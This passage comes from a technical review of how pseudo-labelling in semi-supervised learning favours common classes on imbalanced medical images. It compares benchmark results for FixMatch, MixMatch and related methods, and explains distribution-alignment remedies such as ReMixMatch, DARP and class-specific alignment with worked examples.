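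| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labelled images and no minimum number per batch, a batch contains only about one labelled image, so the pseudo-labels account for 99% of the loss. Their share of the influence was almost the same in the second round of the two-class example. Repeating the labelled images more often helps only up to a point, as a minimum of 64 per batch raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4%. The network's architecture also mattered. With 500 labels and both remedies, a different network still had an error of 29.5%, and Arazo and colleagues concluded that it had fitted incorrect pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Adding random colour changes and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 10.9%.

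All these experiments used classes of equal size. The loss also included a term that pulled the average prediction towards equal class shares, which would have suppressed much of the drift towards a few classes. The results are therefore better evidence about overconfidence than about class skew. On clinical data, the same term would favour rare diseases too strongly.

Early errors seem to do the most harm. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) tested this with FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch that sets a separate threshold for each class. It reports that adding pseudo-labels from another source helped more at the start of training than later, when the model had already trained on many of its own mistakes.

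### Unequal gains across classes and patient groups

If errors reinforce themselves, correct predictions should too, and classes that start well should gain the most. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found this pattern with several semi-supervised methods. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 labelled images per class, the model was accurate on cars early on and kept improving, while its accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low. When five classes, including dogs, had only 12 labelled images each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

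To compare classes, they defined the benefit ratio, the share of the possible improvement that semi-supervised learning achieves:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The benefit ratio is calculated from the accuracies of the semi-supervised model, a baseline trained only on the labelled images, and a model trained with true labels for every image. Suppose the baseline correctly classifies 80% of ordinary moles and 40% of dermatofibromas, and the model trained with all the true labels classifies 90% and 70%. If the semi-supervised model achieves 88% and 37%, its benefit ratios are 80% for moles and −10% for dermatofibromas. Overall accuracy would still rise because moles are far more common.

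Zhu and colleagues observed higher benefit ratios for classes with higher baseline accuracy, in both photographs and text, even when all classes were the same size. Their theoretical explanation considers a single round in which the baseline labels every unlabelled image. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the retrained model is at most

$$\bar\eta + P(\tilde Y \ne \tilde Y^*) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

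where $\bar\eta$ is the share of wrong labels in the combined training set and $N$ is its size. The middle term reflects how uncertain the pseudo-labels are, and is negligible when each image gets a single definite class. More images reduce the last term, but every wrong label adds to the first. A class loses, according to these bounds, when the wrong labels cost more than the extra images bring.

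By this reasoning, pseudo-labels don't necessarily harm a rare class. With $\delta = 0.05$, and counting only a class's own images, the break-even error rate would be about 25% for the largest TissueMNIST class and about 73% for the smallest. A model learns so little from fifteen labelled images that even poor pseudo-labels could improve it. These are worst-case bounds, not predictions, but they are a reason to measure the effect on each class separately.

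Zhu and colleagues also found unequal gains across demographic groups in a dataset of online comments that mention people's race. With 400 labelled comments, the benefit ratio ranged from −14% for harmless comments mentioning Latino people to 29% for harmless comments mentioning white people. But toxic comments mentioning white people also had a negative ratio, −10%. Balancing the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data reduced the standard deviation of the ratios from 19 to 15 percentage points. Doubling the labelled comments as well reduced it to 8 and left no negative ratios.

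Patient groups could be affected in the same way. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites a 2024 audit by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly all medical imaging models performed differently depending on patients' age, sex or race. A model that is less accurate for older patients, for instance, will give their images worse pseudo-labels, and training on these could widen the gap. Zhu and colleagues tested no medical images, so this is an inference. For face photographs, *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) proposes accepting equal numbers of pseudo-labels for men and women, but equal numbers make less sense for diagnoses because their true frequencies differ.

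### When the loop corrects itself

The same loop can also remove more errors than it adds, as FixMatch's low error rate on CIFAR-10 shows. Even the classifier in the two-class example can recover if it is trained on its full predicted probabilities for all 10,000 images instead of on thresholded labels. In the second round it assumes a disease prevalence of about 1%, but these "soft" labels imply an average prevalence of 2.4%, because strong signs of disease in some images outweigh the mistaken prior. With 2.4% as the new prior, the average rises again, and repeated rounds approach the true value of 10%. This works because the classifier still has an exact model of what each class looks like, which a real network never has.

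Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed a classifier that learns a flat boundary between two overlapping clouds of points, using a new batch of unlabelled points in each round. When the classes were of similar size, repeated self-training performed nearly as well as training with true labels. With strong imbalance, it still outperformed training on the labelled data alone but did much worse than training with true labels. The calculations use a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although Takahashi also compared its predictions with numerical experiments.

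Takahashi attributes the shortfall to two parts of the classifier that get out of proportion over many rounds. The weights set the direction of the boundary, and a constant shifts it towards one class. Keeping the constant at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to definite labels brought performance close to that of training on true labels, even with strong imbalance. The two-class example gives bleaker results because its classifier started with perfect knowledge of the two classes, so retraining could only damage the prior. A classifier that starts from a handful of labelled images has much more to learn, so it can improve overall even while its class balance gets worse.

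Confidence thresholds can help or harm for a similar reason. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) proves that rejecting uncertain examples can improve self-training, though the process can still get stuck at a poor solution. According to Takahashi, the precise part of that analysis covers only balanced classes, where a threshold doesn't favour either class. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) summarises other guarantees, which require well-separated classes in which correct labels can spread from each image to its neighbours. Graded diagnoses and look-alike tissues often don't meet this condition.

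The amount of training between labelling rounds also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 passes through the data per round in a speech task. With 50 passes and labels for 1% of the data, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results. Long training probably lets a model memorise its errors before it labels the data again. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) links such failures to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output represents the original data less and less accurately, and mentions mixing real data into every round as a possible remedy. FixMatch already does this and updates its pseudo-labels at every step.

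Wang and colleagues, who studied FixMatch on balanced classes, consider it almost impossible for the model to correct a wrong pseudo-label on a confusing image. But the skew they measured eased after the early stages of training, and their class averages can't show how many individual errors persist. To find out, researchers would have to track the pseudo-labels of the same images through training.

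## Measured effects on tissue, retinal, heart and chest images

Medical studies rarely track pseudo-labels during training. They usually compare the finished classifier with a baseline trained only on the labelled images, which shows whether the unlabelled images helped but not why. Huang and colleagues presented the fullest such comparison at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

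Huang and colleagues tested six semi-supervised and seven self-supervised methods on PathMNIST, TissueMNIST, TMED-2 and AIROGS, under conditions that a hospital research group might face. They left the labelled images imbalanced instead of choosing equal numbers per class. Each method ran on one graphics card for a fixed time: 25 hours for PathMNIST, 50 for TissueMNIST and 100 for each of the other two. During that time, a program repeatedly drew random settings, such as the learning rate, and trained a model with them. It kept the model with the highest balanced accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images not used to train the model. The validation set was never larger than the labelled training set. For TissueMNIST, each had 400 images.

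They ran the whole search five times per method and averaged the results on the test images. The baseline was the best of three models trained only on labelled images: one with ordinary training, one with mixup, and one that learns similar features for images of the same class. They ran only seven of the 13 methods on AIROGS to limit computation. The table gives the baseline's balanced accuracy and each method's gain or loss in percentage points. It covers all six semi-supervised methods and the three self-supervised methods that ran on every dataset.

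| Method | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST | TMED-2 | AIROGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best labelled-only model | 69.8% | 33.9% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Plain pseudo-labelling | +0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Mean Teacher | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 | not run |
| FixMatch | +9.3 | +2.9 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| FlexMatch | +11.1 | +4.5 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| CoMatch | +14.1 | +0.2 | −3.0 | not run |
| MixMatch | +12.4 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
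| SimCLR (self-supervised) | +11.0 | +5.9 | −7.8 | +1.6 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | +12.1 | +6.2 | −6.0 | +0.9 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | +12.6 | +6.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

Plain pseudo-labelling did worse than training without unlabelled images on three of the four datasets. FixMatch helped a lot on PathMNIST and a little on TissueMNIST, made almost no difference on TMED-2, and clearly reduced performance on AIROGS. MixMatch was the most reliable method, with a worst result of −0.2. Even with its gain on TissueMNIST, FixMatch reached a balanced accuracy of only about 37% there, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight classes, so many of its pseudo-labels probably came from a poor classifier.

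MixMatch differs from FixMatch in two ways that are relevant to class bias. It has no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled image contributes to training, and it keeps its targets as probabilities and only sharpens them. With the usual setting, sharpening turns a prediction of 0.70 healthy and 0.30 diseased into 0.84 and 0.16. FixMatch would discard that image, while MixMatch trains on it with a target that still includes some probability of disease. But sharpening favours the more probable class, so MixMatch is not free of the bias either. Huang and colleagues suggest that speed is a more practical reason for MixMatch's success. On AIROGS, it completed 111 combinations of settings in the time that FixMatch needed for 59.

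### What the losses on AIROGS can and cannot show

Some of these results are consistent with pseudo-label bias. Plain pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and FlexMatch all use confidence thresholds, and all three lost accuracy on AIROGS, where glaucoma is rare, while MixMatch gained 5.7 points. FixMatch also did worse as the imbalance grew. It gained 9.3 points on PathMNIST, whose classes are nearly equal in size, and 2.9 on TissueMNIST, whose imbalance ratio is 9 to 1. It lost 4.5 points on AIROGS, where healthy eyes outnumber those with glaucoma by about 36 to 1 in the unlabelled set.

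But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of other differences between them, such as image size, number of labels and room for improvement. The baseline on TMED-2 is already 94.9%, which leaves little room for improvement. Huang and colleagues also mention TMED-2's unsorted unlabelled images as a possible reason for the poor results.

The comparison reports one balanced accuracy per method and dataset, and no pseudo-label errors by class. This is the main obstacle to attributing losses to biased pseudo-labels. A loss of 4.5 points on AIROGS could mean that sensitivity to glaucoma fell by 15 points while specificity rose by 6, as would be expected from bias towards the healthy class. It could equally mean that both fell by 4.5 points, which would suggest that the network had learned worse features.

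The self-supervised methods use no pseudo-labels, yet DINO lost 3.8 points on AIROGS, nearly as much as FixMatch. On TMED-2, all seven self-supervised methods did worse than the baseline, by 1.9 to 18.8 points. Unlabelled medical images can therefore fail to help for reasons unrelated to pseudo-labels. Strong distortions are another possible cause, since they might erase the subtle signs of glaucoma. But they can't fully explain the losses, because plain pseudo-labelling used only flips and crops and lost 3.2 points.

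Some of the drops in performance also depend on the hyperparameters. Huang and colleagues tried taking the hyperparameters from another dataset and adding the validation images to the training set, which doubled the training labels on AIROGS to 1,200. With hyperparameters from CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 74.5%, compared with 67.2% when they were tuned on AIROGS, but MixMatch failed to train. FixMatch stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% with either set, and the extra labels didn't help it, so its failure on AIROGS looks more persistent than FlexMatch's.

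Chance in the test set is an unlikely cause, because with 600 glaucoma images and 5,400 healthy ones, the standard error of a balanced accuracy near 70% is about one point. It is harder to rule out chance in the selection of labelled images. All five runs used the same 60 glaucoma images for training, and Huang and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to repeat the work with other samples. If those 60 cases were unusually severe or mild, every run would have been skewed in the same way.

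Researchers could answer this question, at least for AIROGS, because graders have labelled all 94,242 images that the experiment treated as unlabelled. Researchers could repeat the FixMatch runs and count how many of the roughly 2,550 glaucoma images in that set received the correct pseudo-label.

### Validation sets larger than the training set

Results on the same kidney cells were more favourable in *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which tested 14 semi-supervised methods on 15 image, text and sound tasks. On TissueMNIST with 400 labels, the labelled-only baseline had an error rate of 54.1%. Plain pseudo-labelling reduced it to 50.4% and FixMatch to 50.9%. Huang and colleagues also used 400 training labels but found that plain pseudo-labelling made the classifier worse.

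Part of the difference may come from how the two groups chose their settings. Huang and colleagues report that the USB team tuned its methods on 23,640 labelled validation images, about 59 times as many as the 400 in the larger training set and almost 300 times as many as the 80 in the smaller one. The USB paper lists no validation images for its image tasks, but according to Huang and colleagues, the team confirmed the number in a GitHub comment.

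A hospital with 23,640 labelled cells would train on most of them rather than divide them like this, and the gain would probably exceed any from semi-supervised learning. With true labels for all 165,466 training images, the error rate was 29%.

A very large validation set hides failures because researchers can use it to recognise and avoid bad settings that they would miss with a smaller one. Based on its share of the dataset, the smallest TissueMNIST class would have about 840 of the 23,640 validation images. It has 15 of the 400 that Huang and colleagues used. If a model finds half of that class, the standard error of its measured recall is less than 2 percentage points with 840 images and about 13 points with 15 images. A researcher with the larger set can see that a setting is harming the rare class and reject it, while a researcher with 15 images can't distinguish a ten-point drop from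 chance.

The reporting rule for USB's image tasks adds to the problem because it counts only a model's peak accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported the best result among all checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at intervals during training, so that they could fairly compare methods that learn at different speeds. But when a model reinforces its own errors, its accuracy can rise and then fall. Sohn and colleagues' FixMatch run with light alteration in both passes, which climbed to 45% and then dropped to 12%, would score 45% under this rule. Choosing a checkpoint is difficult in practice. Huang and colleagues saw neighbouring checkpoints with similarly low training losses differ by more than five points in test accuracy.

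Validation size can't explain the whole contrast, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. USB used balanced labels, with 10 or 50 per class, which removes one source of bias before training starts. It also started with networks pretrained on other images, and it scored them by plain error rate, which depends mostly on common classes. The largest TissueMNIST class makes up 32% of the test images and the smallest 3.5%. Ten more points of recall on the largest class would produce FixMatch's entire improvement of 3.2 points, and a simultaneous 20-point loss on the smallest class would offset only 0.7 points of it.

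USB ranks FixMatch and FlexMatch well above MixMatch across all its image tasks, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues concluded. But on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, MixMatch had a lower error rate than either, with 80 labels and with 400. The disagreement comes largely from USB's other image tasks, and the TissueMNIST results give little reason to doubt MixMatch's reliability on medical images.

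Wang, Chen and colleagues found that all the methods did relatively poorly on TissueMNIST and suggested that biased pseudo-labels "might produce a destructive effect", but they didn't test this by counting pseudo-labels by class. Four of the methods adjust their pseudo-labels towards a target class distribution. With equal numbers of labels per class, the obvious target is an equal share for each, but the largest class of unlabelled cells is nine times the size of the smallest. All four methods had higher error rates than FixMatch at both label counts, which is compatible with harm from biased pseudo-labels, although the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs.

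### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of FixMatch on Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, avoided some of these problems by giving FixMatch and its labelled-only baseline the same tuning budget and keeping the labelled set imbalanced. FixMatch used the unlabelled retinal images effectively. It helped more when they added methods to counteract the imbalance in the loss on unlabelled images. It brought no substantial gain on CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection.

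The retinal result is indirect evidence that class bias in the pseudo-labels was reducing accuracy, because a correction for imbalance would have had little to improve if they had been unbiased. The result also shows that FixMatch's underperformance on AIROGS doesn't extend to every set of retinal photographs.

The rarity of some findings may explain part of the disappointing result on CheXpert. Pneumonia appears in 2.4% of the training studies, so a model that uses only this prevalence gives every image a 97.6% probability of "no pneumonia". If a program applies a threshold of 0.95 to each finding separately, that is enough for a negative pseudo-label. Even an X-ray whose features are twice as likely with pneumonia as without it would be labeled negative, while a positive label needs a likelihood ratio of about 770. Most pneumonia pseudo-labels would then only reflect the prevalence.

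The null result depends on the version of FixMatch. In *Distribution-Aware Multi-Label FixMatch for Semi-Supervised Learning on CheXpert*, Ihler, Kuhnke and colleagues (2024) report a 2.6% gain in AUC after adding a correction for the class distribution. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

### Starting from pretrained encoders

By 2025 few researchers would have trained such a classifier from random weights. They would usually have started from an encoder, a network already trained on millions of other images to turn images into features. Better features could reduce pseudo-label bias by separating look-alike classes before any pseudo-labels are assigned. But they don't change how common each class is, so a calibrated classifier with a fixed threshold would still favour the common class wherever classes overlap.

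In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, ordinary pretraining on ImageNet raised the best methods' final balanced accuracy only slightly, by less than three points, though it made training faster and less variable between runs.

The clearest measurements with a foundation model come from everyday photographs. *ULFine* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP as the encoder on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, counted the pseudo-labels by class, and compared two ways of adapting the model. Training only a final classifier on top of the frozen encoder produced many wrong pseudo-labels, mostly with low confidence. Lightweight fine-tuning, which also updates a small part of the encoder, produced fewer wrong labels but made the model more confident in them, so the confidence threshold filtered out fewer of them. Both methods raised overall accuracy but helped the rare classes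 little.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the model on labelled photographs with a class ratio of 100:1 and unlabelled photographs that were either balanced or skewed the opposite way. The model still assigned many unlabelled photographs to the classes that were common in the labelled set. Better features therefore did not remove the bias that the model had learned from the labels.

For medical images, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, included a dataset of retinal photographs in five classes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They used two general encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and two kinds of lightweight fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. They chose all settings without validation labels, using measures such as how well the model's features form groups. Besides FixMatch, they tested a single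 round of self-training. A fine-tuned model labels every image, with no threshold, and a fresh copy of the encoder then trains on those labels. The accuracies on the retinal images were:

| Encoder and fine-tuning | Labels per class | Labelled only | FixMatch | One round of self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 40 | 35.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| CLIP, LoRA | 80 | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
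| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 40 | 34.4% | 29.0% | 34.4% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 80 | 39.0% | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 40 | 40.7% | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 80 | 48.0% | 41.2% | 49.6% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 40 | 34.4% | 38.7% | 34.9% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 80 | 53.1% | 45.6% | 56.0% |

FixMatch did worse than the labelled-only model in six of eight cases, while the single round of self-training never did. This is consistent with the threshold and continuing feedback causing the harm, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including their use of strong distortions.

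Little can be inferred from these figures about the direction of any bias, because they are overall accuracies with no results by class. The labelled set had equal numbers in each class, whereas most eyes in a screening population are healthy, so a model trained on it would tend to overpredict disease. If the test images follow the population, FixMatch's drops in accuracy could come from healthy eyes labelled as diseased, the reverse of the usual bias towards the majority class.

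Encoders trained on medical images have produced better results, at least for some classes. In *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection*, Alkhan, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied cancer that grows around or into nerves, in slides of the colon, prostate and pancreas. They used Virchow-2 and UNI, two encoders trained on pathology slides. They first trained on 262 labelled slides, then added pseudo-labels from 90 more, keeping only predictions with probability above 0.9. With Virchow-2, the pseudo-labels alone raised the F1 score for invasion from 0.740 to 0.804. The score reached 0.832 after experts also reviewed the labels and added more examples of benign tissue.

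With UNI, the F1 score for invasion, the class of most clinical interest, hardly changed (0.826 to 0.829). Recall rose from 81% to 87%, but precision fell from 84% to 79%. The F1 score for nerve fell with both encoders, from 0.836 to 0.810 with UNI and from 0.832 to 0.756 with Virchow-2. Invasion is cancer in contact with a nerve, so the two classes look alike, and the models may have started to label some ordinary nerves as invasion.

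The reported nerve scores combine the effects of the pseudo-labels and the expert review, so either could be responsible. The test set is also small, with 45 slides. Alkhan and colleagues found that models trained on the original slides mistook scar-like tissue in the pancreas, glands in the colon and small blood vessels for nerve or invasion, even at high confidence thresholds. They attribute these errors to a shortage of such tissue among the labelled benign examples. Pretraining the pathology encoders on millions of slides evidently didn't prevent them.

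### Measurements that would show the bias

To show pseudo-label bias directly, a study has to report the precision and recall of its pseudo-labels for each class. It should also report coverage, the share of a class's images that receive any pseudo-label, right or wrong. With coverage, readers can tell whether a class has low recall because the threshold rejects its images or because they get the wrong label, which need different remedies. In the two-class example with 9,000 healthy and 1,000 diseased images, coverage was 73% for healthy images and 14% for diseased ones. Only 41% of the diseased images that entered training had the correct label. Readers could not detect either problem from the precision of the disease labels, which was 97%.

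In an unlabelled archive, experts can estimate precision quickly by checking a sample of the accepted pseudo-labels. Estimating recall takes far more work because they have to find the cases that the model missed. At a prevalence of 2.7%, a random sample of 1,000 retinal photographs contains about 27 with glaucoma, and a recall of 50% measured on those 27 has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. Even well-labelled collections can have too few images of one class. Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, pooled three sources of breast tissue into a test set with nearly equal classes. One source contributed only six patches without tumour, so they did not report a separate result for its test set.

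To show whether the bias grew, a study must record each class's share of the accepted pseudo-labels, and its share of all predictions before the threshold, at regular intervals rather than only at the end of training. If a class is well represented in the predictions but disappears from the accepted labels, the threshold is excluding it. If its share of the predictions also shrinks, the classifier is drifting. This check works without true labels because the prevalence of each class in a fixed archive doesn't change while the model trains. Some early change is normal because easy classes reach the threshold first, but a share that keeps falling after the first stages is more worrying.

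Calibration also needs to be checked for each class, because an average over all images mostly reflects the healthy majority. Zhaksylyk and colleagues treat the number of images that pass the threshold as a secondary sign of good features, but it can't replace this check because an overconfident classifier also passes more images. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be biased, as the two-class example showed.

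The images used for the check should have the same prevalence as the unlabelled set. In the AIROGS experiment, the labelled and unlabelled sets differ in prevalence, so a glaucoma prediction of 0.95 that is calibrated on the labelled images would be right only about 83% of the time on the unlabelled ones.

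## Matching pseudo-labels to an expected class distribution

Researchers who know roughly how common each class is among the unlabelled images can use distribution alignment during training. This method rescales the model's predictions so that their average over the unlabelled images moves towards a target class distribution. For example, if melanomas should make up 20% of an archive but the model's predictions for melanoma average 16%, the program can raise every melanoma probability a little before it assigns labels.

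### Rescaling each prediction

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, adapted the idea from a 1992 paper in which John Bridle and colleagues proposed maximising the mutual information between a classifier's input $x$ and its output $y$:

$$\mathcal{I}(y;x) = \mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[p(y \mid x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x))\big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many classes. The second term favours confident predictions on individual images, as pseudo-labelling already does. The first is largest when the model predicts every class equally often, which is the wrong goal for imbalanced data. Berthelot and colleagues therefore left out the first term and corrected each prediction $q$ directly:

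$$\tilde q = \text{Normalize}\left(q \times \frac{p(y)}{\tilde p(y)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the target share of each class, taken from the labelled images, and $\tilde p(y)$ is the model's average prediction over the last 128 batches of unlabelled images. "Normalize" divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. For an invented archive of three kinds of skin lesion, the calculation runs as follows:

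| | Mole | Melanoma | Dermatofibroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model's average prediction | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Factor (target divided by average) | 0.875 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Prediction for one image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After multiplication | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After renormalisation | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The most probable class changes from mole to dermatofibroma. Alignment also affects which images pass a confidence threshold of 0.95. If the model predicts 0.96 for mole, 0.03 for melanoma and 0.01 for dermatofibroma, alignment lowers the mole probability to 0.93, and the image loses its pseudo-label. An image predicted as 0.87 dermatofibroma and 0.13 mole gains a pseudo-label because alignment raises the dermatofibroma probability to 0.95.

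On one 250-label sample of CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch had an error rate of 5.9% with alignment and 7.3% without it. Sohn and colleagues added alignment to FixMatch and reduced its average error with 40 labels from 11.4% to 9.5%. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally large, so the target in both experiments exactly matched the true class distribution.

### Why a calibrated classifier keeps its skew

In the earlier two-class example, 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled images show a disease, and a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 58 of them as diseased and 85 as healthy. Its average predicted probability of disease is 10%, so if the target is also 10%, both factors equal 1 and alignment changes nothing. The skew comes from the threshold, which the program applies after alignment.

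Alignment slows the drift in later rounds. In the second round, the classifier's assumed healthy-to-diseased ratio was 97:1, and its average disease probability fell to 2.4%. Rescaling to a 10% target multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.5. With rescaling, there are 22 correct disease labels instead of 3, and about 175 diseased images are labelled healthy instead of 426. Both figures are still worse than in the first round.

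A deliberately wrong target of equal class shares would have a larger effect. The first-round factors are then 5 for disease and 0.56 for health, which cancels the 9:1 prior. The classifier labels 318 diseased images correctly and mislabels only 7 as healthy. But it also labels 60 healthy images as diseased, so the precision of the disease labels falls from 97% to 84%.

Some methods move the target part of the way towards equal class shares. *Flexible Distribution Alignment* (Sanchez Aimar, Helgesen and colleagues, 2023) describes an extension of CReST that starts from the labelled class shares and makes the target more balanced over successive rounds of training. A common way to smooth a target is to raise each share to a power below 1 and renormalise. With a power of 0.5, a 90:10 target becomes 75:25.

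### Adjusting all pseudo-labels together

Multiplying by a ratio of averages does not guarantee that the new average equals the target, because renormalisation changes each image by a different amount. In the second round above, it is still below 10% after rescaling. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, solved this with a method known as DARP, which adjusts all the pseudo-labels at once. It looks for the smallest total change that gives every class its target count:

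$$\min_{\hat y}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat y_m \,\|\, \hat y_m^{\text{orig}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat y_m(k) = M_k, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat y_m(k) = 1$$

Here $\hat y_m^{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction for image $m$, $\hat y_m$ is the adjusted prediction, and $M_k$ is the target number of images in class $k$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. The weight $w_m$ is 1 divided by the entropy of the original prediction, which penalizes changes to confident predictions more heavily. For two classes, the weight is 5.0 for a 95:5 prediction and 1.4 for a 50:50 prediction, so the adjustment mostly changes uncertain predictions.

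The problem is convex, and Kim and colleagues prove that an alternating procedure converges to its only solution. The procedure alternates between scaling the classes to match their target counts and making each image's probabilities add up to 1. Ten steps were enough in practice. Before this procedure, the program keeps only the highest predictions for each class, up to twice its target count, and sets the rest to zero. It repeats the adjustment every ten training steps, but only after the first 40% of training, because early pseudo-labels are too inaccurate.

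With equal weights, exact matching would restore the 9:1 prior in the second round of the two-class example. There would again be 58 correct disease labels and 85 diseased images labelled healthy, so DARP would undo the drift but leave the original skew.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a class ratio of 100:1 in both the labelled and unlabelled data, correcting the overall class shares of the pseudo-labels evidently left much of the bias in place. DARP raised FixMatch's balanced accuracy from 71.5% to 75.5% and ReMixMatch's from 73.8% to 75.8%. Without DARP, retraining only ReMixMatch's final classification layer, with equal emphasis on every class, raised its balanced accuracy to 81.4%. Adding DARP raised it to 83.5%.

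### A separate average for each class

A single average over all images can hide errors that cancel out. If the model mislabels as many melanomas as moles as the reverse, the class shares look right. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Specific Distribution Alignment for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Classification*, therefore keep a separate average prediction for each class $i$. They compute $\lambda_i^x$ from the labelled images of that class and $\lambda_i^u$ from the unlabelled images for which the model currently considers it the most probable. An unlabelled image whose top class is $i$ then gets

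$$\tilde q = \text{Normalize}\left(q \times \frac{\lambda_i^x}{\lambda_i^u}\right)$$

Huang, Wu and colleagues derive the formula above from a change of basis, which in linear algebra converts coordinates from one set of reference directions to another. They treat the class averages on unlabelled images as one set of coordinates and those on labelled images as the other. A full conversion would use a matrix relating every class to every other class, but they keep only its diagonal. Ordinary alignment is the special case in which all classes share one average.

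They also found that the labelled averages can themselves favour common classes, so they flatten each one by raising it to the power $T_i = 1 - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the model's average confidence in the correct class. This can change predictions drastically. If labelled moles have an average prediction of 90% mole, 7% melanoma and 3% dermatofibroma, then with $T_i = 0.1$ the target becomes 40%, 31% and 29%. If the unlabelled average is still 90%, 7% and 3%, an image predicted as 80% mole and 15% melanoma becomes 24% mole and 44% melanoma. Much of the effect therefore comes from deliberate rebalancing, not from matching labelled and unlabelled images.

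The second component is a queue that stores the pseudo-labelled images for training and limits how many each class can contribute. An image enters if its aligned probability exceeds a low threshold, at most 0.25 in the best-performing version. The queue length for each class depends on the model's confidence in that class:

$$\text{len}_i = \left\lfloor L\, \frac{c_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j c_j^{\gamma}} \right\rfloor$$

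$L$ is the total length, and $\gamma = 0$ gives every class an equal share. In the skin lesion experiments, equal shares gave 43.6% balanced accuracy, while $\gamma = 1$, which makes the lengths proportional to confidence, gave 48.2%. Huang, Wu and colleagues think that $\gamma = 1$ keeps the queue closer to the true class distribution.

On HAM10000, the skin lesion collection behind DermaMNIST, they compared the full method with versions that lacked one part. The balanced accuracies were:

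| Method | 175 labels | 350 | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 28.7% | 39.8% | 36.7% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| FixMatch | 29.2% | 36.7% | 39.5% | 43.8% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary alignment | 29.0% | 40.4% | 36.7% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Queue without class-specific alignment | 29.0% | 40.9% | 41.2% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Full method | 31.0% | 42.1% | 44.4% | 48.2% | 50.7% |

Ordinary alignment was hardly better than using no unlabelled images. The full method was best throughout, and with 1,200 labels it came within one percentage point of the 51.6% reached by a model trained with true labels for every image. But the test set has only 50 images per class, which gives each figure a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Varying the queue threshold also moved the 800-label result between 43.0% and 48.4% with no clear trend. The advantage over the labelled-only baseline is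 probably real with 600 or more labels, but its size is uncertain.

On CheXpert, the method raised the AUC from 0.558 to 0.650 with 100 labelled X-rays and from 0.635 to 0.679 with 500. GLM, which blends pairs of images and their internal features, did slightly better at every label count despite having no alignment step.

The third dataset, Kvasir, contains 47,238 frames in 14 classes, taken by cameras that patients swallow. With 9,918 labels, class-specific alignment reached a balanced accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 18.9% for the labelled-only baseline. BiS, which changes how often training draws images from each class, reached 84.1%, although it barely beat the baseline on HAM10000. Huang, Wu and colleagues split the frames at random, so nearly identical frames from one video may have appeared in both the training and test sets. This could have inflated the scores, especially for a method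 that trains on the same rare images many times.

### Adding the target to the loss

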